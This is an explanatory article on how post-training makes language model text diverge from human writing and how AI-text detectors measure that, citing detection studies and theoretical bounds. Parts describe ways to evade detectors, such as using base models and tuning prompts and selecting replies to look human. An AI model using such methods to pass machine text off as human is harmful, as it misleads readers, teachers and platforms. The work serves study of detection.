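# How instruction tuning and RLHF move language models away from human text

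## What does it mean for a model's text to be far from human text?

A language model is a program that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To generate text, a sampler repeatedly draws a token using these probabilities and adds it to the text. Developers build chat assistants such as ChatGPT from language models in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large corpus, most of it written by people. This produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a tuned model, which answers questions and follows requests instead of only continuing the text.

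Post-training also changes how the model writes. Several groups have reported that tuned models give less varied answers than their base models, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) start from this finding in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* Other researchers have asked whether tuned models' text is easier to recognise as machine-made, and whether models from different companies have come to sound alike. The answers matter beyond style because some arguments about AI safety assume that a system trained on human text will behave much as people do.

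The phrase "far from human text" compares two probability distributions over the possible texts in a given context. The human distribution, $h$, gives the probability that people would write each text, and the model's distribution, $m$, gives the probability that the model would.

### What pretraining aims at

A model's probability for a whole text $x$ is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to make the average negative log of that probability, over texts from the corpus, as small as possible:

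$$L(m) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim h}[-\log m(x)] = H(h) + \mathrm{KL}(h \,\|\, m)$$

For now, $h$ is the distribution of the corpus. Its entropy, $H(h)$, measures the unpredictability of the writing, which no model can remove. The KL term measures the mismatch between the corpus and the model. It is zero when their distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when $m = h$. Statisticians call this procedure maximum likelihood because it picks the parameters that make the corpus most probable.

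Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat pretraining this way, and their optimal base model matches its training distribution exactly. Sampling from such a model at temperature 1, meaning directly from its probabilities, would produce each kind of text as often as it appears in the corpus. If one document in a thousand were a soup recipe, about one sample in a thousand would be too. Typos and false beliefs would also appear as often as they do in the corpus.

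Real base models fall short of this. Kalai and colleagues note that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus occur only once, for example, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, because nothing in the data lets it work out a birthday it has not memorised. They still expect a well-trained base model to be calibrated, in the sense that the texts to which it gives high probability make up the same share of its samples as of the corpus. If the shares differed, making all those texts slightly more or less probable would lower the loss, so training would not be finished. OpenAI's published plots for GPT-4 fit this pattern, with good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Calibration is a weak test of closeness, though, because a model that spread its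 probability evenly over every possible string would also pass.

Even a base model may not be a pure model of what people write. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" them on another 100 billion, deliberately including instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare them for later training. Midtraining is under 2% of the total, but it comes late, so the Olmo 3 base model is already a little removed from human text. Where a developer does not publish its data, outsiders cannot tell how far removed its base model is.

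### What the later stages aim at

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the pretraining loss but changes the training text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts went into a model's training, describes a stage in which the developer collects prompts and responses, then trains the model to predict the next token of each response. People need not have written the responses. Karouzos and colleagues report that one line of Olmo 3 models was trained at this stage on about 2.3 million reasoning traces generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Another line used about 2.2 million examples that drew on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A model that fitted such data perfectly would match the output of other tuned models.

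Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) drops the prediction target. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3. Raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns a score $r(x, y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$ such that the gap between two scores predicts which response a rater will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

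$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim m}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, m_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model as SFT left it and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain the penalty: it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it guards against collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. But the penalty ties the model to the SFT model. Human text enters only through whatever SFT has preserved of it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, adds a difference in grain. Instruction tuning corrects the model one token at a time towards a specific response, whereas RLHF scores whole responses and also teaches the model which kinds to avoid.

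Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. It trains directly on pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{m(y_w \mid x)}{m_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{m(y_l \mid x)}{m_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

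where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the starting line. How often people actually write either response does not come into it.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a fixed rule replaces the reward model. The rule checks, for example, whether a math answer is right or whether a program passes its tests. The reward depends only on correctness, so it doesn't constrain the wording. In the Olmo 3 runs that Karouzos and colleagues studied, this stage also had no KL penalty, so nothing in its objective kept the model close to its earlier distribution.

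Of these stages, only pretraining targets human text as such. Developers intend post-training to move the model some distance from the human distribution. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model that imitated people faithfully would assert it in half of its answers on the subject, which developers don't want. A measurement of distance from human text therefore cannot show by itself whether the change was good.

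### What the sampler does

The text that comes out of a model also depends on how the sampler uses its probabilities. Temperature $T$ reshapes them. If $m(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ in the present context, the sampler draws instead from

$$m_T(v) = \frac{m(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{w} m(w)^{1/T}}$$

A sampling temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and in the limit as $T$ approaches zero, the sampler always picks the most likely token.

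Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. The sampler keeps a set $S$ of tokens and rescales what is left:

$$m_S(v) = \frac{m(v)}{\sum_{w \in S} m(w)} \ \text{ if } v \in S, \qquad m_S(v) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

In top-k sampling, $S$ is the $k$ most likely tokens. In top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, $S$ is the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so it is larger when more continuations are plausible.

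Sampling settings can move a model's output away from the human distribution without changing the model. Suppose that 60% of people, asked to name a pet, say "dog", 30% say "cat" and 10% say "rabbit", and that a base model has learned exactly these probabilities, with each answer a single token. At $T = 0.5$, the model answers "dog" 78% of the time, "cat" 20% and "rabbit" 2%. With $k = 2$, it answers "dog" 67% of the time, "cat" 33% and never "rabbit". Top-p with $p = 0.85$ gives the same result as $k = 2$, because "dog" and "cat" together reach 90%.

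Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, sampled 5,000 passages from the base model GPT-2 Large and found that at full temperature the text became incoherent. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens that together received too much probability. After drawing one bad token, the model recovered poorly. Always choosing the likeliest text produced repetitive loops instead, and ordinary human writing is seldom the most probable text. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, review similar results, including the finding that a translation model's likeliest output is often the empty string.

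Researchers still commonly sample with truncation and low temperature. Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their Olmo 3 models at $T = 0.6$ with top-p at 0.95, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1. Researchers who compare models have to report their sampling settings, since settings alone can make text less varied.

### Measuring the distance

A tuned model given the same pet question at full temperature might answer dog 93.4% of the time, cat 6.3% and rabbit 0.3%. How far is that from the human 60%, 30% and 10%?

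Total variation distance (TV) adds up the gaps between the two sets of probabilities and halves the sum:

$$\mathrm{TV}(h, m) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x |h(x) - m(x)|$$

Here the total variation distance (TV) is half of 0.334 + 0.237 + 0.097, or 0.334. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) uses an equivalent definition, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. Here that event is the answer "dog". TV ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same text.

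KL divergence averages the log ratio of the two probabilities, and the order matters:

$$\mathrm{KL}(h \,\|\, m) = \sum_x h(x) \log \frac{h(x)}{m(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, h) = \sum_x m(x) \log \frac{m(x)}{h(x)}$$

With natural logarithms, $\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,m)$ is 0.55 in the pet example and $\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,h)$ is 0.30. If the model's 0.3% for "rabbit" moves to "dog", $\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,m)$ becomes infinite, because people sometimes answer "rabbit" and the model never does, while $\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,h)$ rises only to 0.32. Pretraining minimises the version with the human distribution first, which heavily penalises omissions. The RLHF penalty puts the model's distribution first, so a model can drop rare answers with little increase in the penalty.

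Detection gives a third measure, and the only one of the three that researchers can apply directly to long texts. A detector gives each text a score for how likely it is to be machine-written. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that it scores a random machine text above a random human one, with ties counting half. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that no detector can beat

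$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

TV is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give any event. So at any threshold, the share of machine texts a detector catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. The curve that plots the first share against the second therefore never rises above the diagonal shifted up by TV and capped at 1, and the area under that capped line is the right-hand side of the formula.

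When the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.68, which is of little use to a teacher checking a suspect essay. To catch 90% of machine texts while flagging only 1% of human ones, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89.

Rearranging the bound gives a minimum distance: $\mathrm{TV} \ge 1 - \sqrt{2(1 - \mathrm{AUROC})}$. If a detector reaches an AUROC of 0.9 on some collection of texts, the two sources in that collection are at least 0.55 apart. If it reaches 0.99, they are at least 0.86 apart. An AUROC near 0.5 is much less informative, because the two distributions may be nearly identical or the detector may just be bad.

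Researchers have to estimate total variation distance (TV) indirectly because they cannot compute it for real prose. The number of possible texts is roughly the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length, and any sample covers only a tiny fraction of them. Sadasivan and colleagues compared the output of GPT-2 models of four sizes with the web text on which GPT-2 trained. They sorted all tokens into five groups and estimated the TV between sequences of groups. The estimated distance fell as the models grew. Merging tokens discards information, so the full distances could be larger than these estimates. Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that detection would get harder as models improve, on the premise that more advanced models imitate human text more closely. That premise is reasonable for models trained to imitate human text, but post-training has other aims, so the premise needs separate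 evidence there.

### One answer and ten answers

For the pet question, a TV of 0.334 caps the AUROC from a single answer at 0.78. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) point out that the optimal detector compares a text's probability under the model with its probability under the human distribution. Here that detector reaches only 0.67. In 56% of cases it is given one human "dog" and one machine "dog" and can only guess.

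Ten answers are much stronger evidence of their source than one. Ten independent human answers are all "dog" with probability $0.6^{10}$, about 0.6%, while ten from the tuned model are all "dog" with probability $0.934^{10}$, about 50%. If both sources were equally likely to begin with, ten "dog" answers put the odds at more than 80 to 1 in favour of the model. A looser rule, which flags any set with at least nine "dog" answers, catches 86% of the model's sets and wrongly flags under 5% of the human ones. The loss of variety shows only in the set, because each of the model's answers is an ordinary one for a person to give.

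Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, for independent samples, the total variation distance (TV) between sets of $n$ model texts and sets of $n$ human texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows, provided the two distributions differ at all. Their bound on the number of texts a detector needs scales with $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$, where TV is the distance for single texts, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the number of texts required. A model could therefore produce texts that are hard to detect individually but lack diversity as a group, or the reverse.

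### Which humans, and in what context?

The calculations so far took $h$ as given, but in practice someone has to choose it. Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem holds for any two distributions, and they note that the human distribution could be that of a single person or a particular group.

The choice of which human text to compare against matters most when comparing base models with tuned ones, because a base model is trained largely on web text while a tuned model writes replies. Lambert gives one model of each kind an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, answers George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida and an online gambling law, and ends with encyclopedia boilerplate about the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The base model's text is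 surely closer to web pages, but the tuned model's may well be closer to what a person would say if a friend asked the question, although few people would include the exact dates of both terms.

A tuned model's text may therefore be far from web text only because most web pages are not replies to requests. It is fairer to compare an assistant with people responding to the same prompt, but such data are much scarcer because someone has to recruit the people. For a base model, the prompt also has to make a human reply the natural continuation. Otherwise the comparison mostly tests whether the model recognised the situation rather than how it writes.

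Whether the model is compared with one person or many also matters, especially for variety. The 0.6% figure for ten dogs assumed ten independent draws from the whole population, in effect ten different people. If each person always gives the same favourite, ten answers from one randomly chosen person are all "dog" with probability 60%, higher than the model's 50%. Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their result with a social media account that can be identified as a bot from its many posts, but a human account's posts also come from one author with settled habits. Repetition that stands out against a population can therefore look quite human against a single person. But a model that answers millions of people takes the place of a population of writers.

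## Are chat-tuned models easier to detect than their base models?

Researchers can compare a base model with its tuned version by giving both the same opening and running their continuations through a detector. In two such comparisons, published by separate groups in May 2026, the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero classed most of the tuned models' text as machine-written and very little of the base models'. An older, smaller study followed one model through its training stages and found the same pattern on one task but not on another.

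### How the detectors work

Pangram and GPTZero are supervised classifiers. Their developers collect many texts known to be human or machine-written and train a neural network to tell the two apart, without specifying which features it should use. *Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026) plots the internal representations of Pangram 3.3.2 and shows human and AI documents separating gradually from layer to layer. A classifier like this learns the differences in its training texts, so its results depend partly on which models produced the machine-written ones.

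Fast-DetectGPT, an open research method, needs no labelled examples. It runs the text through a language model $p$, the scorer, and checks whether the text keeps to tokens that the scorer finds likely. In its simplest form the score is

$$d(x) = \frac{\sum_j \left[\log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}) - \mu_j\right]}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}}$$

where $x_j$ is the token at position $j$ and $x_{<j}$ is everything before it. The terms $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are the mean and variance of the log probability that a random draw from the scorer would have at that position. If the scorer itself wrote the text at full temperature, the numerator averages zero. Text that sticks to likely tokens scores higher.

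If a scorer has learned the human answers to the pet question exactly (60% dog, 30% cat, 10% rabbit), human answers average zero. The tuned model answers "dog" 93.4% of the time, and its scores average 0.6 for a single answer, 1.9 for a set of ten and 6.0 for a set of a hundred. The effect of a steady preference for likely tokens grows with text length, which is one reason detectors do better on long texts. A base model that matched the scorer would average zero at any length if it sampled at full temperature.

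### One opening sentence, two versions of a model

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, tested the base and tuned ("instruct") versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They took 256 human-written and 256 AI-generated passages from RAID and MAGE, two benchmarks for testing detectors. The passages included scientific abstracts, books, news and encyclopedia articles. They gave each model the first sentence of each passage and had it write one continuation. Two detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, then estimated the probability that a human wrote the continuation, without seeing the original first sentence.

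GPTZero gave the Llama base model's continuations of human-written openings an average 96.7% probability of being human-written, and Pangram gave them 98.8%. The instruct model's continuations averaged 30.3% and 17.1%. The gaps were similar for Qwen3-8B.

These averages give a lower bound on the distance between the two Llama models' outputs. The average of a score that runs from 0 to 1 can differ between two sources by at most their total variation distance (TV), which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one source into the other. Pangram's averages are 0.988 and 0.171, so the TV between the base and instruct continuations of these openings is at least about 0.82, give or take a few hundredths for sampling error. GPTZero's scores give a lower bound of 0.66. Post-training clearly changed the text a great deal, but neither figure measures how far the base model's text is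 from human text.

All the continuations looked slightly less human after AI-generated openings, but the gap between base and instruct models remained. The base model's high score therefore can't depend mainly on having a human sentence to imitate.

Xu and colleagues sampled at $T = 1.0$ with top-p at 0.95, so they did not sample from the models' full distributions. Top-p removes up to 5% of the probability at each step, which blocks up to 15 unusual choices, on average, in a 300-token passage. They used the same settings for both models, so the instruct model was not sampled more cautiously. But the base model's near-perfect human score is for text sampled with some unlikely tokens excluded.

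As a control, Xu and colleagues trained the instruct models further on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using the plain next-token objective of pretraining. If post-training lowers the human score, this further training on ordinary prose should raise it again. They repeated the test with the same openings, and the retrained models regained a large part of the lost human score in both model families and with both kinds of opening.

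The extra training did not use a detector, so the models could not have learned to fool one. It also left the architecture and most of the training history unchanged. The control is therefore evidence that detector scores depend on what a model has recently learned to write, rather than on a fixed trait of its model family or of neural text in general.

What the web text fixed is less clear. It may have undone specific habits from post-training, or it may have taught the model to continue an article from its first sentence. An assistant given only a sentence about a police force might comment on it, summarise it or offer help, and a detector would easily catch any of those responses. So some of the regained score could come from a change of genre. The obvious remedy is to ask the tuned model for an article in the format it expects, as the second group did.

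### More models and matched lengths

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh et al., 2026) compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Mistral, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models. It used 100 human texts from each of five genres: scientific abstracts, short fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news. The base model received the first 75 to 100 tokens of a text, usually under a line such as "The following is a short story." The tuned model received a chat request to write a text of the same genre on the same subject, starting with the same opening words. The researchers removed the shared opening before scoring.

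Anand and colleagues also addressed two other explanations. Detectors do better on long texts and tuned models tend to write at length, so the researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. A base model might also pass as human only because its text is too garbled to resemble a chatbot's, so they filtered out degenerate base outputs and used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to help pick sound ones. The base texts in this comparison are therefore better than the model's typical output.

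Pangram flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Pangram's 89-point difference again means that the total variation (TV) distance between the tuned texts and these selected base texts is at least about 0.89, because flagging is a yes-or-no event. The sampling settings were the same as in the study by Xu and colleagues.

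The size of the tuned model made little difference to detection. In a further test on eleven tuned models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-32B, Pangram's detection rate ranged from 95.6% to 100%, and was 99.2% for the smallest model. By contrast, Dhingra and Pruthi (2026), in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, found that text from base models in four families, with roughly 7 to 30 billion parameters, generally evaded even the newer Pangram 4.

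Of the seven detectors Anand and colleagues used, all but Fast-DetectGPT flagged tuned text more often than base text. They attribute the exception to Fast-DetectGPT's unreliability, since it also had a higher false-alarm rate on human text. This explanation is reasonable, because a detector that often flags human writing will also often flag base-model writing, which leaves less room for a gap. Still, the large differences come from the more accurate detectors, and the two most striking come from supervised classifiers.

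When each model gets its natural prompt, the two versions no longer receive the same input. The tuned model gets a description of the topic, which the base model does not see, and an explicit request to write. Anand and colleagues acknowledge this problem and, as a check, gave the base and tuned versions of three models identical raw text. The tuned version's detection rate was still higher, by 50.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 30.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 89.9 for Gemma-2-9B.

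Prompt format matters, and how much seems to depend on the model, but even the smallest of these gaps is large. The raw-text check is also imperfect, because tuned models wrote noticeably worse in that format. Since no single prompt is fair to both kinds of model, the case for a real effect of post-training depends on finding the gap in both formats.

Although the tuned model's text was easy to detect, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually preferred it to the base model's. Comparing continuations for 50 of the openings, Claude chose the tuned model's 94% of the time for fluency and 97% for relevance. Claude is itself a tuned model and may well favour text that resembles its own, but people in a small human evaluation also preferred the tuned model's text.

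### One model followed through its stages

The two 2026 comparisons tested finished products, so they can't show whether SFT or RLHF caused the difference. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, Xu and Zubiaga (2025) compared three versions of Llama-7B: the original, one after SFT, and one after reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for RLHF. They made this comparison on two tasks: answering questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, and following general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset.

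The figures are AUROC values, which measure how well Fast-DetectGPT and GPTZero distinguished 100 machine texts from 100 human ones for each version.

| Task and detector | Base | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| StackExchange, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| StackExchange, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

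On instructions, both detectors improved at each stage. On StackExchange questions, Fast-DetectGPT did slightly worse at each stage, while GPTZero improved after SFT and then fell back almost to where it started. With 100 texts per class, values like these have a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.04, so the rise from 0.68 to 0.91 is far too big to be chance, but the fall from 0.91 to 0.84 might be. Xu and Zubiaga conclude that RLHF makes text easier to detect, but only the instruction-following half of their results supports this.

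Length explains some of the rise on instructions. After SFT, the average output was three times as long as the base model's, and it grew again after RLHF. When asked what soil suits a cactus, the base model replied, "Sandy soil is suitable for cactus," while the RLHF model wrote a paragraph covering pH, compost, watering and sunlight. Both detectors did better on longer outputs, and GPTZero doesn't accept texts under 150 characters, which rules out the base model's reply. Anand and colleagues matched lengths and still found a large gap, so length can't be the full explanation, but it may account for much of the rise here.

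The human texts for the instruction task also match the instructions poorly. They are long expert answers from PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, whereas the instructions cover topics as varied as badminton and cacti. A detector could partly be separating biomedical prose from general advice. An AUROC of 0.91 implies a TV of at least 0.58 between the two collections, but some of that distance comes from the difference in subject. That difference was present for all three versions of the model, so it is a poor explanation for the rise.

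Xu and Zubiaga suggest that the pattern failed on StackExchange because the answers mix prose and code, which they think GPTZero in particular was not equipped to handle. Another possible explanation is the training data. For StackExchange, they trained on answers from the site, mostly written by people. The AlpacaFarm model learned its responses from text-davinci-003, a tuned OpenAI model, and the "human" preferences behind its reward model came from language models imitating human raters. Post-training therefore pulled Llama towards the output of other tuned models on instructions, but towards human answers and what look like human preferences on StackExchange. If detectors respond to resemblance to chatbots, detection should improve on instructions but not necessarily on StackExchange. Xu and Zubiaga also suggest that exposure to machine-written text explains the rise on instructions,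 but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to settle the matter.

The detector results in this study differ from those of Anand and colleagues. Fast-DetectGPT outperformed GPTZero overall in the 2025 study but was the unreliable one in the 2026 study. Results for a commercial detector can go out of date quickly, and GPTZero may have changed between the two studies. Xu and Zubiaga describe it as relying on perplexity (how improbable a text is to a language model) and on how much the text's sentences vary, while Xu and colleagues describe it as a neural classifier trained on large corpora.

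### Using the reward as a detector

On the instruction task, RLHF added detectability beyond what SFT had done. The RLHF objective gives a reason to expect this. For a prompt $x$, the model that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty gives each response $y$ the probability

$$m^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, m_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by $m_{\text{ref}}$ and taking logs gives

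$$\log \frac{m^*(y \mid x)}{m_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

The left-hand side is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is what an optimal detector compares. For a given prompt, $Z(x)$ and $\beta$ are constants, so ranking responses by reward is the best possible way to tell the RLHF model's responses from the SFT model's. With $\beta = 0.5$, for instance, if one response scores one point higher than another, RLHF multiplies its probability relative to the other by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

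This reasoning covers only the step from SFT to RLHF, and a real training run stops short of the exact maximum. To detect machine text in general, the reward also has to separate tuned models' text from human text. ReMoDetect (2024) found that reward models tended to score tuned models' text higher than human text, and used that difference to build a detector.

A model of human preferences can rate human writing lower than machine text because few people write to please a rater who is comparing two answers side by side. Xu and colleagues cite work that found a strong preference for headings, lists and bold text among voters on LMArena, a site where visitors choose between chatbot answers. Most human prose has none of these features. A detector that relies on reward could therefore wrongly flag people who write in the thorough, neatly organised way that raters like.

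### What Pangram is built to catch

Pangram has mostly tested its detector on tuned models. In the *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) checked whether an early version could recognise text from models it had not trained on. They used 1,300 examples from each of seven open models, all of them tuned, including Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat and Vicuna-13B. They reported that the detector caught more than 99.6% of the text from every model, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The test showed that the classifier could generalise from some chatbots to others, but it provided no evidence that the classifier would also generalise to base models.

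The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) reports the company's claim that Pangram 4, released that year, identifies 99.66% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.0041% of human text, or about one document in 24,000. Pangram's technical report, as Dhingra and Pruthi describe it, excludes base-model text from the detector's scope, so "AI text" here doesn't cover everything a language model writes. They also cite the company's view, which its critics share, that post-training leaves statistical signatures a detector can pick up.

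The exclusion matters little in everyday use, since nearly everyone who gets a language model to write an essay or a review uses a tuned one. But detection rates for tuned models can be lower outside the company's benchmarks. Dhingra and Pruthi measured a Pangram 4 detection rate of 77% for Claude Opus 5, a tuned model from Anthropic, across creative writing, document-based answers, health questions and instruction following.

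Dhingra and Pruthi urge detection companies to add base-model text to their training data. Until someone tries this at scale, detectors may label such text "human" as much because they lack training examples as because it resembles human writing. Xu and colleagues leave open whether current methods could learn to recognise true base models at all. They also ask whether post-training has to leave a visible mark, or whether developers could train assistants without one.

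Retraining a detector could not raise the limit on detection set by the total variation distance (TV) between human and model text, which applies to every detector. If the TV between a base model's essays and human essays were 0.2, a detector that wrongly flagged only one human essay in 24,000 could catch at most about 20% of the model's essays, however much base-model text its developers collected.

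## Is base-model text close to human text, or only unfamiliar to detectors?

Pangram and GPTZero rated most base-model text as human. That could mean the text is close to human writing, or only that it differs from the machine text the detectors were trained on. A classifier trained on chatbot essays but no base-model text may label as human anything that doesn't sound like a chatbot.

### What the detectors learned from

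Pangram's training method partly supports this objection. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* describes using a language model to write a counterpart to each human document in the training set, on the same topic and at the same length. The prompts are requests, such as one for a review of a named business with a given star rating and word count. Base models don't reliably carry out requests, so the machine half of the training set will tend to come from tuned models. All eight models in the report's main benchmark are tuned. Academic researchers make similar choices. Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026), in *SPADE*, trained a detector on machine text from nine families of tuned models, then restricted their test on RAID to seven tuned models because those are the most widely used.

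Emi and Spero then run the classifier over a large pool of human documents, add a sample of those it wrongly flags to the training set, each with a new machine-written counterpart, and retrain. Repeating this cut the false-positive rate on held-out human text from 2.29% to 0.02%, but it probably also makes the detector label doubtful cases as human. Base-model text with only faint signs of its origin could then pass even if the training set had included such text.

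Other detectors also have trouble with unfamiliar generators. *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2025) found that a detector trained on one model easily recognises text from others in the same family but struggles with text from unrelated ones. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) reports that supervised detectors do very well on familiar kinds of text and much worse on other kinds. GPTZero may be a partial exception. Accounts of how it works differ, but the research group Epoch AI describes a May 2026 version as still based on perplexity. If so, a lack of base-model training examples would matter less for GPTZero than for Pangram.

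The theory of detection in Pangram's *When Will AI Become Undetectable?* (2026) suggests another reason why base models pass. It treats each model as a single author with recognisable habits, and attributes the assistant's helpful, clear manner to supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A base model takes its manner from the context and can write like many different people, so it may have fewer fixed habits to recognise. That would be a real difference from tuned models rather than a gap in the detectors' training data.

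### Training a classifier on each model

To tell these explanations apart, researchers can train a separate classifier for each model, using that model's own output and human text that matches it in topic, genre and length. They then compare the classifiers' error rates on new texts. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, a classifier that flags the set of texts $S$ has accuracy

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[m(S) - h(S)] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(h, m)$$

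where $m(S)$ and $h(S)$ are the shares of machine and human texts it flags. Rearranging gives $\mathrm{TV} \ge 2a - 1$. An accuracy of 80% therefore puts the two sources at least 0.6 apart. Low accuracy proves less, because a stronger classifier might do better, so each model needs the same type of classifier and the same amount of training text.

*When Detection Fails* (2025) tested detectors on social media posts, including posts from language models further fine-tuned for that kind of writing. Detection worked when the researchers could use the model that had written the posts, but was much worse when they had no access to the fine-tuned model. From the weaker results alone, a reader could have wrongly concluded that the posts were close to human text, when they were unfamiliar to the detectors.

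### Replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind that included modern base models. They had nine open models write one-sentence replies to real social media messages in the style of particular users. Four were base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Apertus 8B. The five tuned models were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, Gemma 3 4B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and a Llama model trained to reproduce the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

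The messages came from 250 users of X, 492 users of the politics forum on Reddit, and 59 clusters of similar accounts on Bluesky, with 20 replies for each user or cluster. Pagan and colleagues sampled every model at $T = 0.8$. They trained BERT, an older and smaller language model often used for classification, to distinguish the generated replies from an equal number of human ones. They tested it on held-out replies and averaged the accuracy over three runs.

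Detection accuracy was at least 85% for every model on every platform when the prompt included a description of the user, a common method in social simulation. The base models were the hardest to detect. Pagan and colleagues then tried to make the replies more humanlike by adding material to the prompt step by step, fine-tuning the models, and finally choosing the best of 20 candidate replies.

| Step | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
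|---|---|
| Add a description of the user, written by GPT-4o | Little change, sometimes a slight rise |
| Add ten of the user's earlier replies | Down about 2 to 6 points |
| Add relevant earlier posts by the user | Down a further 2 to 10 points |
| Fine-tune the model on the training replies | Mixed, with rises for some base models |
| Choose the most human-looking of 20 replies | Typically 5 to 10 points below the best result without selection |

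Before the final selection step, the best settings lowered detection accuracy for the base models to between 75 and 85%. Tuned models improved more, especially with fine-tuning, which narrowed the gap, but the base models almost always remained the hardest to detect. Even with selection, accuracy did not fall to 50%, the level of guessing, for any model. The paper's headline figure of 70 to 80% fits these optimised replies better than those to ordinary persona prompts. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was no harder to detect than the smaller base models.

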